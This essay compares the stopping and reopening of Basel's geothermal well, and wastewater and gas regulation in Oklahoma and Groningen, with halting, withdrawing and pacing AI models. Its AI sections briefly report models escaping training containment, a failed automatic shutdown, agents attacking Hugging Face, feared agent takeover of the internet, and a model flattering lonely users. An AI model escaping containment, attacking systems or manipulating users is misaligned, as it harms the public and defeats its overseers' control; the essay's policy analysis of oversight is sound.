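After almost a year without a detectable tremor, one of ML 1.6 occurred in December 2014. Activity rose again from the middle of 2016, with a tremor of ML 1.9 that October. *Basel Induced Seismicity* (Kraft, Herrmann and colleagues, 2018) reports that the pressure had reached nearly 9 bar by January 2017, still less than a fifth of Geopower's limit. Tremors became much more frequent in February and March.

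The tremors' locations fitted the Service's warning. Since the closure, most had come from the northern and southern edges of the reservoir, and from January 2017 the active area grew northwards into rock that had been quiet for ten years or had never been active. Wiemer and colleagues concluded that closing the well had plausibly caused the increase, but they could not entirely rule out that the tremors would have increased even if it had stayed open.

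### Reopening the well

Wiemer and colleagues estimated the risk for the next twelve months if the pressure did not change much. They put the chance of an earthquake of ML 2.0 or more, which a few people might feel, at 55 to 85 per cent, and the chance of one of ML 3.0 or more, which could crack plaster, at 10 to 30 per cent. These estimates imply a b-value of about 0.8, which would make the chance of ML 3.4 or more, the size of the 2006 earthquake, roughly 5 to 16 per cent. The canton's fact sheet put the chance of another earthquake like that one at about 5 per cent, the low end of this range.

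The canton decided to open the well in March 2017, more than four years after tremors first returned. The canton had closed the well on the condition that it would be reopened if tremors increased, but the condition, as Wiemer and colleagues describe it, set no threshold for the increase and no deadline for acting. Officials and seismologists met about the tremors in May 2015 and January 2016. The canton then asked for a detailed analysis, which took most of another year, and got a second opinion from NORSAR, a Norwegian research institute, before deciding.

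Part of the delay arose because the network and the methods of analysis had changed several times between 2006 and 2012, so the seismologists first had to make ten years of data comparable. They used template matching, in which a computer searches the recordings for smaller copies of a known earthquake's wave. *Long-term decay and possible reactivation of induced seismicity at the Basel EGS* (Kraft, Herrmann and colleagues, 2016) reports that this method found about 100,000 tremors from the six days of injection, where earlier analysis had found 13,000. *A Consistent High-Resolution Catalog of Induced Seismicity in Basel* (Herrmann, Kraft and colleagues, 2019) notes that few consistent records cover all phases of such a project. Engineers planning how to end one therefore have little data to learn from.

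*Basel to reopen geothermal well* (Richter, 2017) describes a careful plan to open the well and lower the pressure in steps over ten weeks, waiting a week after each step. The engineers would continue only if there were few or no tremors, and could close the well again at any time. The work cost IWB 250,000 francs and lasted from July to October 2017. Wiemer and colleagues expected an open well to reduce the average rate of tremors by 50 to 90 per cent, though possibly only after months or years. They also expected the rock to need another 10 to 20 years to settle, regardless of any intervention.

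They had suggested drawing the water out faster later on, at 0.1 to 1 litre a second. Recovering all the remaining water at that rate would take between about three months and a little over two years, though full recovery is unlikely.

The largest tremor in the two years after the opening was ML 1.1 (Kraft and Wiemer, 2019, *GEOBEST-CH2*). It is hard to say how much the opening helped, because the tremors had already become much rarer since their peak in February and March. Roughly once a month, about 20 cubic metres of water flowed out of the well over a day or two, probably driven by gas, and then the water level sank again.

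In August 2026 IWB announced that it was preparing to seal the well permanently. Prime News reports that deposits had blocked the well at a depth of about 730 metres. From 7 September to 9 October a drilling company was due to break through the blockage, clean the well to 4,700 metres, and inspect the walls with ultrasound cameras. IWB wants to know the well's condition before deciding how to seal it. It said activity around the well had fallen considerably in recent years and experts thought new earthquakes unlikely, but the Seismological Service was still to monitor the work.

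### What remains after a model is switched off

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can stop it far more completely than engineers can stop an injection. A model with open weights is much harder to stop. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, and its weights became public on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). During the twelve days in between, Moonshot could still have withdrawn the model. Now it could ask websites to delete the file, but it couldn't reach the copies people have already downloaded or find out how many there are. Engineers at Basel, by comparison, recovered 38 per cent of the water they had injected.

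Moonshot reduced one danger before release by removing material about cyberattacks from the model's training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026). The new score was still far above the previous model's 33 per cent. For open weights, removing material is a better safeguard than training a model to refuse, because users can retrain a downloaded model until it stops refusing. But they can also train it on the missing material.

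The rock under Basel slowly returns to its natural state, but a downloaded model stays as capable as it was on the first day. The danger from the model may still shrink, because an old copy becomes less useful to attackers if companies repair the software flaws it can find. Attackers will probably prefer a newer model anyway. Biological weapons are a worse case, because a vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute than a software update.

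Withdrawing a model can also harm people who rely on it. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, including some who regarded the model as a friend, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it on a given day. That is 100,000 people for every 100 million users, and those who stay with an old model longest are likely to be the most attached to it.

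This is awkward for a developer if the attachment is part of the harm. Suppose a model flatters lonely people and encourages them to withdraw from their friends. The people it has harmed most may also suffer most when it disappears, and have the fewest friends left to turn to. Phasing the model out gradually, with plenty of warning, would be kinder but would leave it running for longer.

Companies depend on a model in a more technical way, because they write instructions for it and adjust them until the results are right. A replacement may respond to the same instructions differently. If each of 40 automated tasks independently has a 95 per cent chance of still working after the switch, the chance that all 40 do is only about 13 per cent. The firm needs time to test the tasks, which it won't have if the developer withdraws the model overnight for safety reasons. It could keep a second model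 tested and ready, but it would have to pay for work it may never need.

A model's output also stays in use after the model is switched off. Suppose a model that writes software introduces a security flaw in one change out of 10,000, and programmers accept 50 million of its changes before anyone notices. Switching the model off prevents new flaws but leaves 5,000 old ones. The programmers then have to find them, which is much easier if they recorded which changes came from the model. Otherwise they have to search all their code.

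Other developers may have trained their own models on the halted model's answers, which can pass on some of its faults. If the original developer has published how it built the model, others can still build something similar after a court orders that developer to stop using the method.

### What a stop plan needs besides the stop

A plan should cover how to reverse the activity as well as how to halt it. At Basel, this required a well that engineers could open, close and inspect years later. They also had to maintain it, as the blockage at 730 metres shows. For a hosted model, reversal may mean restoring an older version, warning users and correcting the model's past work. A developer can do almost nothing to reverse the release of open weights, so it has to be much more certain before publishing them. Hosting the model for longer first would help, because the developer could watch how people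 used it while it could still be withdrawn.

The plan also needs monitoring that leads to action. The canton's condition for closing the well was sensible, but it would have been stronger with a set number of tremors and a deadline for responding. The Seismological Service had detected no tremors near the well for nearly three years before the closure. By the 3/n rule, the true rate was probably no more than about one a year. At that rate, four or more tremors within a year would occur by chance only about 2 per cent of the time. The canton could have promised to begin opening the well within three months of a fourth tremor in any one year. The seven tremors of 2012 and 2013 would have triggered that response more than three years before the well was actually opened. The delay did no harm, but nobody could have known that in advance.

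A developer could make a similar promise about a model it has withdrawn. For example, it might search software every three months for faults the model introduced, and warn the affected companies within a week if it finds more than a certain number. It would need records to do this, but a brief record of which version produced which piece of code would often be enough. Keeping every conversation for ten years would seriously intrude on privacy.

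Someone has to be responsible for these duties after the project ends. Geopower existed to build one power station, and in May 2012 the Seismological Service took over its monitoring on behalf of the canton. Kraft and Wiemer report that the canton paid for the sensors in the boreholes, and IWB paid for the analysis and for extending the network. Basel was fortunate that the project's largest backer was a public utility that still existed twenty years later. An AI start-up may be bankrupt within two years, and its records may be lost. A regulator could require the start-up to name a successor and set aside money for the monitoring before release.

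## Paying for the damage and deciding whether to resume

Geopower Basel had 50 million francs of liability insurance, in two policies of 25 million each. One covered the company as the builder. The other covered its operations and professional work, and applied where a contractor's insurance didn't pay or the damage exceeded 5 million. At the end of January 2007, the government of the canton of Basel-Stadt reported that the company had passed the claims to its insurers, and that lawyers were still working out who was liable and what the policies covered.

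The canton might have had to pay as well. Under the Swiss Civil Code, landowners who overstep their property rights are liable for the damage even if they were not careless, and the canton owned the land under the rig. It had no special insurance against this liability.

### Six, seven or nine million francs

Reported costs range from 6 to 9 million francs. Wiemer and colleagues write that people claimed 6 million and received most of it. Baisch and Martin write that the operator's insurance paid 7 million. In December 2009 Swissinfo's *New findings bury Basel’s geothermal plans* put the total cost of the damage at about 9 million, and Gysin (2009) reported for the Associated Press that the project had already paid that much in compensation.

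These figures can't all measure the same thing, because insurers don't normally pay more than people claim. The 9 million might include inspections and administration, or damage from the later earthquakes, but neither news report itemizes it. The 7 million is probably the best figure for compensation, since Baisch and Martin say who paid and for which earthquake, and they worked on the official study of the damage.

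Swissinfo reports thousands of damage claims. If there were 2,500, the average payment was about 2,800 francs, perhaps enough to replaster and repaint a room or two. Many old houses have cracks in the plaster, and without a survey from before the injection, new cracks are hard to tell from old ones. Most measuring stations recorded shaking too weak to crack plaster, so some claims were probably for older damage.

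It still made sense for the insurers to pay. If 30 per cent of the claims were unjustified and an expert charged 1,500 francs to inspect a house, each inspection would cost more than the 840 francs it saved on average. An insurer might have fought the claims anyway if it could have argued that the earthquake was natural, but the instrument readings made that hard to argue.

### The trial of Markus Häring

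Public prosecutors began looking into the earthquakes within weeks, and Häring stood trial in December 2009. According to Swissinfo's *Earth-shaking energy project cleared in court*, he was accused of causing property damage and flooding. The same article of the Swiss criminal code covers causing a flood and causing a building to collapse. The prosecutor asked for an 18-month suspended sentence. Gysin reports that Häring could have faced up to five years in prison if the judge had found that he damaged the properties intentionally.

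Häring told the court that the strength of the largest earthquake had surprised him. "We had very little knowledge of seismicity" before drilling, he said, and he called the earthquakes a learning process for everyone involved. He also said that the team had known what was going on every minute and could act instantly. According to Gysin, he added that they stopped the water immediately after the magnitude 3.4 earthquake, but the pumps had already been off for about five hours when it struck.

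The court acquitted him because he had acted in line with the scientific knowledge of the time and had not played down the risks. This is hard to reconcile with Huggenberger's account, in which experts had agreed a year before the injection that a magnitude 3.4 earthquake could happen. But someone can know that an earthquake is possible without intending the damage. The chief prosecutor said he would consider an appeal, though he had already achieved his main aim of having a court examine the matter.

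The acquittal concerned only Häring's personal guilt. Householders could receive compensation without proof that he had done anything wrong, so he could argue that nobody had known better while his client's insurer paid for plaster repairs.

### What the risk study found

On 22 January 2007, the Regierungsrat suspended the project indefinitely and decided to ask the cantonal parliament to pay for a full risk analysis. It expected the work to take a year or more, but the results did not appear until December 2009. Wellstein lists the six firms that carried out the study under the name SERIANEX, short for Trinational Seismic Risk Analysis Expert Group.

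The group first asked whether the project could trigger another earthquake like the one in 1356. It built a three-dimensional model of the rock around Basel and identified eight fault zones big enough to produce a large earthquake. There was little evidence of how deep some of them went, so the group used records of past earthquakes to estimate their greatest extent. It then estimated how often each fault would naturally produce a large earthquake, and simulated how the reservoir would change the stress on that fault. The reservoir could shift the timing of a large earthquake, but by so little that the group called the risk negligible.

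For smaller earthquakes near the well, the group combined a simulation with experience from other projects. It also assessed how easily buildings within 12 kilometres would be damaged, and used this to estimate repair costs from the shaking. Baisch and Martin summarise the results.

| | Finishing the reservoir | 30 years of operation |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes that people would feel | Up to 30, of which 9 might equal or exceed that of 8 December 2006 | 14 to 170 |
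| Most likely damage | 40 million francs | 6 million francs a year |
| Extreme case | 15 per cent chance of more than 600 million francs | Not given |

Swissinfo's figure of about 200 tremors is roughly the sum of the two upper limits. The sources disagree about the largest earthquake to expect. Baisch and Martin put it at about magnitude 5, while Swissinfo and Lee give 4.5. Lee also mentions 4.1 for finishing the project as originally planned. None of them explains the difference, which matters because a magnitude 5 earthquake releases five or six times as much energy as a magnitude 4.5 earthquake.

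The figure of 40 million francs is plausible, given the damage from the December earthquake. That earthquake cost 7 million, so nine more like it, the upper end of the estimate, would cost 63 million.

Mignan, Landtwing and colleagues (2015) describe the study's risk estimates as subjective and rather high. They repeated the analysis with a logic tree, which lists and weights the alternative assumptions at each step, so readers can see how much the answer depends on them. Wiemer, one of the co-authors, was from the Swiss Seismological Service, which had advised the canton on the original study.

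### 220 million francs of damage

The study's estimates of 40 million francs of damage during construction and 6 million a year for 30 years add up to 220 million, for a project with a budget of about 80 million. Even if the estimates were double the true figures, the damage would exceed the cost of building the plant.

The sum understates the average damage, though. A 15 per cent chance of losing more than 600 million francs makes the average loss during construction at least 90 million (0.15 × 600 million), even if every other case causes no damage. The 40 million is therefore the most likely loss, not the average. Swissinfo wrongly reported it as the maximum. Geopower's two policies together would have covered only a twelfth of a 600 million franc loss, leaving householders, the canton or the company's owners to pay the rest.

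Comparing damage with the budget also leaves out what the plant would have earned. Lee gives its planned output as 31 million kilowatt-hours of electricity and 48 million of heat a year. If electricity sold for 20 centimes a kilowatt-hour and heat for 7, the plant would earn about 287 million francs over 30 years. Finishing it would have cost another 24 million, which with the 220 million of damage makes 244 million and leaves 43 million for running the plant. If the figure for the construction phase is 90 million instead of 40 million, the project loses about 7 million even before operating costs.

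At these invented prices, the project was a marginal investment, and the extreme case made it a bad one. But the calculation counts a franc of profit and a franc of damage equally, although the utilities would have sold the energy and the cracks would have appeared in other people's houses, up to 12 kilometres away and some of them in France and Germany. It also puts no price on fear, or on being woken by an earthquake several times a year. SERIANEX considered the risk of injury low, but judged that the property damage alone might be unacceptable under the criteria of the Swiss ordinance on major accidents.

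### The site and the technology

The canton cancelled the project in December 2009, the same month as Häring's trial. According to Lee, it could have let the operator continue as planned, change the design, or stop and keep monitoring for some years.

Changing the design was more promising than the cancellation suggests. In one simulation, circulating 50 litres of water a second for a year caused an earthquake of up to magnitude 3.3, while 10 litres a second caused none. The group also suggested using several small reservoirs instead of one large one. But circulating less water would produce less energy to sell, and the group was not asked to assess whether such a plant could pay for itself. Wellstein thinks further work on the alternatives might have allowed the project to continue, within limits. Baisch and Martin were more cautious because none of the alternatives they considered could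 rule out earthquakes.

The study attributed the problem to the site because an earthquake of a given size does more damage under a dense city, and because Basel's earthquakes had been exceptionally strong compared with those at other geothermal projects. It said that the risk might be much lower elsewhere in Switzerland, but that each site would need its own assessment. Its objection also applied only to deep granite. The geothermal researcher Eva Schill pointed out to Swissinfo that a plant in Riehen, a suburb of Basel, had by then drawn on natural hot water 1.5 kilometres down for 15 years without causing a noticeable tremor.

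Geothermal power kept its reputation in Switzerland but still fell behind schedule. Wellstein recalls forecasts that, after a successful start in Basel, geothermal plants would supply 3,300 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2035, about 5 per cent of Swiss consumption. The country still has no geothermal power station, and the engineers behind its leading project blame the Basel earthquakes for a delay of almost 20 years.

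### Haute-Sorne

That project, at Haute-Sorne in the canton of Jura, uses the staged method that engineers developed after Basel. *First results from the exploration phase of the Haute-Sorne EGS project* (Meier, Zingg and colleagues, 2025) describes a permit with 136 conditions, 21 of them about induced earthquakes. Five independent experts advise the canton. The operator has liability insurance of 100 million francs, twice Geopower's cover. Inspectors have recorded the condition of more than 2,000 buildings, which will let owners and the insurer check whether a crack was there before the project.

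Opponents fought the project for years despite the conditions. Canton du Jura's *Grandes étapes du projet et décisions des autorités* (2026) traces the dispute from the first contacts in 2012. The canton approved the project in 2015, and nine opponents took their case to the Federal Supreme Court, which rejected it in 2018. Opponents also collected 4,134 signatures for a cantonal popular vote, but a court ruled that their proposal conflicted with federal law. Parliament then voted 30 to 25 for an immediate and permanent halt, but the vote did not bind the government.

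By then the government had already suspended the Haute-Sorne project, after the Pohang earthquake of November 2017. Meier and colleagues report that, according to the operator's own analysis, the conditions at Haute-Sorne would have prevented an earthquake like the one at Pohang. In 2019 the Swiss Seismological Service concluded that the conditions were appropriate and that Pohang was no reason to abandon the project. The government still opened proceedings in 2020 that could have revoked its approval, and allowed work to resume only in 2022, after negotiating stricter safeguards. The federal government increased its contribution to as much as 90 million francs, more than the whole budget at Basel.

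Residents remained sceptical. Cantonal law did not provide for the consultative vote the municipality wanted, so the municipality sent out a questionnaire in 2024. About 36 per cent of people replied, and 73 per cent of those opposed the project. Opponents may have been more likely to reply, but those who did still made up about 26 per cent of everyone asked.

In July 2025 the engineers carried out a small test injection. *Rapport d'activité 2025* (Français and Lupi, 2026) reports that the engineers stopped on 14 July, after tremors had twice reached the agreed magnitude, and immediately opened the well to release the pressure. At Basel it had taken seven hours to open the well. The engineers had injected 430 cubic metres of water and recorded more than 3,300 tiny tremors. Nobody felt an earthquake or reported damage.

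The test is good evidence that the stop rule works, but weaker evidence that the project will succeed. The operator now expects each full stimulation to need 1,700 to 4,300 cubic metres of water, between four and ten times as much as the test had used when it reached its limit. Geothermie-Schweiz, the industry association, is more optimistic. Its *Résultats encourageants pour le projet Haute-Sorne* (2025) reports that the test made the rock over 100 times more permeable, and that the rock was more than 60 times less prone to earthquakes than Basel's. On this basis, the association expects that the engineers can open enough rock in each section while staying within the limits.

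The seismogenic-index formula gives a rough estimate of the remaining risk. The full programme of about 30 stimulations would use 50,000 to 130,000 cubic metres of water, or 4 to 11 times the volume at Basel. With Basel's lower index and its b of 1.58, but one-sixtieth as many tremors per cubic metre, the chance of an earthquake of Mw 3.1 or more is 1 to 3 per cent. That is much lower than Basel's 17 per cent, and fewer people live nearby. But the estimate assumes that one short section of a well, tested for six days, represents all the rock around a horizontal well up to 1,500 metres long.

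The patronage committee, which the federal government set up to watch over the project, had expected a decision on the main stimulation in spring 2026. RFJ's *Le Gouvernement ne se prononcera pas cette année sur la suite du* (2026) reports that on 28 October the government announced it would not decide that year, because the canton's independent experts had asked the operator for more information. Meyer (2026), in *La géothermie profonde piétine*, expects a delay of some months.

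### Restarting AI training after a pause

OpenAI resumed training its most capable models after 11 days, about a hundredth of the time between the stop at Basel and the project's cancellation. *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the arrangements OpenAI had in place by November. Frontier training ran without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually searched for weaknesses in the containment. OpenAI could also halt a job through its new Control Room.

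OpenAI itself decided that it was ready to resume. Neither California's SB 53 nor the EU's AI Act requires an outside body to approve a restart. At Basel, Geopower also wrote the first report on what had gone wrong, within a month of the earthquake. But the canton then had other experts check the report, and it made its own decision about whether the project could resume.

A short pause can be long enough for software, because engineers can repair a fault in an afternoon and test the repair the same evening. Nobody could repair the rock under Basel. But OpenAI had also tightened its rules during its first pause, and the second escape came about five weeks after it announced that pause. The company would have had a stronger case for restarting if it had set out beforehand what the new safeguards had to be shown to do.

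For example, the automatic shutdown had failed on 20 September, so one condition for restarting could have been a series of shutdown drills. By the 3/n rule, 300 successful drills in a row would show with 95 per cent confidence that the shutdown fails less than about once in 100 attempts. At 35 seconds each, they would take about three hours. The drills would have to cover different kinds of job and different faults. An outside evaluator could choose the faults without telling the engineers in advance.

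The experts at Haute-Sorne can delay a restart by asking a question the operator can't yet answer. A similar group for AI would need access to confidential details and would have to work much faster, since a developer whose rivals are still training can't wait a year. The group could have a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, to approve the restart or publish what was missing.

### Who pays when the cause is in dispute

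Basel's householders sometimes had trouble proving the damage, though the cause of the shaking was clear. When AI harms people, the loss is often obvious, and the difficulty is proving that the model caused it.

Some AI cases are as simple as Basel. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about 800 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees, because the chatbot on its website had misinformed him about discounts for bereaved travellers. The passenger had a screenshot of the answer. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

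Proving how a conversation affected someone is much harder. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denied causing the death and pointed to his earlier suicidal thoughts and what it called his misuse of the service. Even with records of what the model wrote, nobody can be sure what he would have done without ChatGPT.

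Civil courts usually ask whether the defendant more probably than not caused the harm. Suppose a new model raises the number of successful frauds in a city from 100 a year to 140. The chance that the model caused any one fraud is 40 in 140, or 29 per cent, so if the victims have no other evidence they all lose. If the number rises to 250, the chance is 60 per cent and they all win, including the 100 who would have been defrauded anyway. At Basel, 15 earthquakes above magnitude 2 had occurred where about 0.5 would have been expected naturally, so the chance that the project caused any one of them was about 97 per cent. A fairer rule would have the developer pay each of the 140 fraud victims in the first case 29 per cent of their loss, but few courts award damages in that way.

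When several companies might have supplied a harmful product, courts have occasionally divided the damages among them. In 1980 California's Supreme Court allowed women harmed by a drug their mothers had taken to claim from its manufacturers in proportion to their market shares, because nobody could establish who had made which pills. Market share would be a much rougher guide to who caused what harm with AI models, because they differ in how often they fail, whereas the pills were practically identical.

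Legislators have made some of these cases easier for claimants. A California law in force since January 2026 bars companies from arguing in their defense that the AI acted autonomously, though they can still dispute that it caused the harm. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so people who are injured or whose property is damaged by defective software don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology's complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect, the causal link or both once the claimant has shown that they are likely. The manufacturer can then try to disprove them.

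The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it would not help a job applicant wrongly rejected by a hiring model. It also lets manufacturers argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a member state has removed that defence. Häring was acquitted of criminal charges on a similar argument, but the Basel householders still received their money, whereas under the directive this defence can leave an injured person without compensation.

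### Insuring a model that everyone uses

The Haute-Sorne permit required the operator to have liability insurance, which it got based on a study that estimated the probability of damage. Neither SB 53 nor the EU's AI Act requires AI developers to carry such insurance. Some insurers sell policies for AI errors, but others are trying to avoid the risk. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered them clauses that exclude harm from generative AI.

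One reason for caution is that many customers may suffer the same failure at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies for 1 million francs each, and each has a 1 per cent chance a year of an AI failure that costs the full amount. If the failures are independent, the insurer can expect about 10 claims a year, and will have more than 20 only about once in 700 years. If all the companies use one model and any failure affects all of them, the insurer can expect no claims in 99 years out of 100 and 1,000 claims in the other. The average cost is 10 million francs a year in both cases, but in the second the insurer has to be able to pay 1 billion at once instead of about 20 million.

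Geopower's insurers had a smaller version of this problem, since one earthquake produced thousands of claims in an evening. They could limit their exposure to 50 million francs because they had insured one company at one site. An insurer with 1,000 AI customers can set a similar limit for each model, but it first has to ask all its customers which models they use, and ask again whenever one switches.

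## Stopping when many operators share the cause

When the engineers at Basel turned off their pumps, nobody else was injecting water into the same granite. An AI developer that halts a deployment has rivals with similar models, and its customers can switch to them the same day, so the halt may move the activity to those rivals without reducing it.

Suppose five developers each have a 2 per cent chance a year of losing control of a model, with serious consequences. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one does is about 9.6 per cent. If one developer stops, the chance falls to 7.8 per cent. But if the other four cut corners in a rush to win its customers, and this raises their risk to 2.5 per cent each, the chance returns to 9.6 per cent.

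Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares AI developers' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each does better by carrying on no matter what the others do. Regulators in Oklahoma faced a similar problem when hundreds of wells were injecting water into the same rock.

### Oklahoma's wastewater

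Oil wells in Oklahoma bring up large amounts of salty water along with the oil. Companies get rid of it by pumping it into the Arbuckle, a formation that lies directly on the hard basement rock, and the pressure spreads from there to faults in the basement. Before 2009 the state typically had one or two earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more a year. In 2015 it had 890, according to Temblor's *Earthquake rate controlled by wastewater?*

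Scientists had linked the earthquakes to wastewater in numerous papers, but state officials were reluctant to acknowledge this publicly until 2015, Public Radio Tulsa (2015) reported. That March the Oklahoma Corporation Commission, which regulates oil and gas, issued a directive covering more than 300 disposal wells. It later added over 200 more, and its "areas of interest" grew to include 21 of the state's 77 counties, according to the Oklahoma Secretary of Energy and Environment's *Gov. Fallin Applauds Oklahoma Corporation Commission for Regulations Addressing Seismic Activity*. The Commission focused first on depth, requiring operators to partly fill wells that reached the lower Arbuckle, close to the basement, with cement so that the water went in higher up.

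The Oklahoma Corporation Commission then began to limit injection volume over whole areas. After earthquakes near Edmond, it ordered some of the nearer wells to inject 13 per cent less by 18 January and 25 per cent less by 1 February (Oklahoma Corporation Commission, 2016). Wells 10 to 15 miles away could continue at their current level, but the Commission warned that further earthquakes might bring them into the plan. The Commission's *Media Advisory* (2016) announced a cut of 54,859 barrels a day, about 18 per cent, across 27 wells around Fairview. Those wells had therefore been injecting about 305,000 barrels a day, more than four times the total volume injected at Basel.

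A magnitude 5.1 earthquake followed in February. Within days the Commission announced a plan for 245 wells across 5,281 square miles (Insurance Journal, 2016). *Oklahoma implements largest reduction plan yet for disposal wells* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2016) reports that the cut under way at Fairview had by then grown to 191,000 barrels a day. The regulators kept finding that their last cut had been too small or had covered too small an area.

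Companies put about 23 per cent less wastewater into the Arbuckle in the earthquake zone in 2016 than in 2015, according to Insurance Journal's *Oklahoma Earthquakes, Saltwater Disposal Volumes Decline* (2017). Earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more fell by 31 per cent on the state's count and by 28 per cent, from 890 to 641, on the federal count. There were about 300 in 2017 and fewer than 200 in 2018. The number began to fall within about a year of the first directive and took about another year to halve.

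The largest earthquake in the state's history, at magnitude 5.8, nevertheless struck near Pawnee in September 2016, about 18 months after that directive. With b equal to 1, the Gutenberg–Richter law gives about one earthquake of that size for every 630 of magnitude 3 or more. By that rough estimate, cutting the number of earthquakes by about a quarter, from 890 to 641, lowers the yearly chance of at least one that large only from 76 to 64 per cent.

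The regulators were only partly responsible for the decline. *Induced Seismicity in Oklahoma* puts the total reduction at more than a million barrels a day across about 700 wells, and attributes it both to the Commission's orders and to the fall in the oil price since 2014, which made many wells unprofitable. There is better evidence for the orders on depth, which addressed a risk that a limit on volume alone would have missed. In an analysis described in the Seismological Society of America's *Plugged Wells and Reduced Injection Lower Induced Earthquake Rates in Oklahoma*, Robert Skoumal and colleagues estimate that if the Commission's cement plugs had applied to only half the volume going into the lower Arbuckle, Oklahoma's earthquake rate in 2024 would have been about 2.5 times higher.

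Oklahomans also disagreed about which companies were to blame. In November 2011 a magnitude 5.7 earthquake knocked rocks from Sandra Ladra's chimney onto her legs. She sued two companies by name and 25 "John Does", because she couldn't tell who else had contributed. In 2015 the state's Supreme Court ruled that she could take her claim to an ordinary court. The Commission could order its cuts without knowing which companies had contributed to the earthquake.

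### Groningen's gas

Gas extraction causes the earthquakes in the Groningen field in the northern Netherlands. As the pressure in the sandstone falls, the weight of the rock above compresses it, and faults slip where one side sinks more than the other. Groningen resembles Basel in having only one operator, NAM, a joint venture of Shell and ExxonMobil. But NAM had about 300 wells drawing on one connected reservoir, so nobody could sensibly blame a particular well for a particular earthquake.

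An ML 3.6 earthquake at Huizinge in August 2012 prompted the mining inspectorate to advise cutting gas production as quickly and as far as was realistic. The government ordered a year of studies first. Meanwhile, NAM produced about 54 billion cubic metres of gas in 2013, more than in 2012.

The government capped production at 42.5 billion cubic metres for 2014 and told NAM to take 80 per cent less from the wells around Loppersum, where the risk was greatest. But pressure evens out across the field, so taking gas elsewhere relieves one district only temporarily. Later decisions lowered the total much further, and NAM produced about 28 billion cubic metres in 2015. After an earthquake of ML 3.4 at Zeerijp in January 2018, the government decided to end production. Production stopped in October 2023, and a law made the closure permanent the following year.

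The number of earthquakes of magnitude 1.5 or more fell from around 30 in 2013 to around 13 in 2016, roughly in line with production. The largest earthquakes were slower to decline. Zeerijp had another earthquake of ML 3.4 in November 2025, two years after gas production ended, because differences in pressure within the field persist.

NAM accepted the link between gas extraction and earthquakes only in 1993, several years after residents and a local geographer, Meent van der Sluis, began arguing for it. The state also had little incentive to hurry, since it earned over 360 billion euros from the field. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2023 that the state and the companies had put gas revenue ahead of the people living above the field.

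Even with one operator, it was hard to show which cracks came from the earthquakes. Since the end of 2016, Dutch law has presumed that earthquake-type damage to buildings above the field comes from gas extraction unless NAM can show otherwise. Like the cap, which helped prevent earthquakes, this rule helped residents claim compensation because it didn't require proof for each case. The cap did mean finding other fuel for millions of boilers built for Groningen's unusual gas, and the Dutch built a plant to add nitrogen to imported gas so that it would burn properly in them.

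### Why a total needs no culprit

In the simplest model, the rise in pressure at a fault is the sum of the rises caused by each well. Suppose 20 wells each add 0.005 megapascals, for a total of 0.1, and the fault slips when the rise reaches 0.08. Any one operator can truthfully say that if it had stopped its own well, the rise would still have been 0.095 and the fault would still have slipped. If every operator injects 25 per cent less, the pressure eventually rises by only 0.075 and the fault does not slip.

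A traffic light at each well would work badly here because all 20 operators would record the same tremor, and each would have a reason to attribute it to the other 19. An operator could also stay within a per-well limit by drilling another well, whereas a limit on the total across all wells would cover the new one too.

This is only roughly fair, because a careful operator with a shallow well has to cut back along with a careless one. The Edmond order also based each company's cut on the volumes it had recently reported, so whoever had injected the most kept the largest share, and a newcomer would have had none. A regulator can auction the allowance instead, but it still has to draw a boundary. The Edmond order allowed its boundary to be moved outwards.

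### Proposals to slow AI together

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which had 1,324 signatures when Willison (2026) described it a few days later. They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that they wanted the means to slow down later, not a slowdown now. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, also describes the tools as meant for use if slowing down ever becomes necessary. In Oklahoma, the equivalent would have been installing meters and giving the Commission its powers before the first large earthquake.

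Anthropic's chief executive went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons: AI was increasingly speeding up the development of the next AI, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents might be able to take over much of the internet, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought an extra year or two for research could greatly reduce the danger, because today's models, unlike those of 2023, are capable enough for researchers to study the behaviour they worry about.

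In November, Amodei outlined a law with five elements in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026): risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier as a whole. He also suggested giving the government power to block training or releases, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Of his proposals, this power is the most similar to the Corporation Commission's authority over wells. Amodei opposes a general pause because he thinks it would delay great benefits and could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He says he cares about delay partly because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

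The speed limit is a waiting period before a new frontier model is allowed to help build its successor. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has so far adopted 14 days, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Reuters links the gap to pressure from investors. Anthropic has also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to at least January to allow time to improve security.

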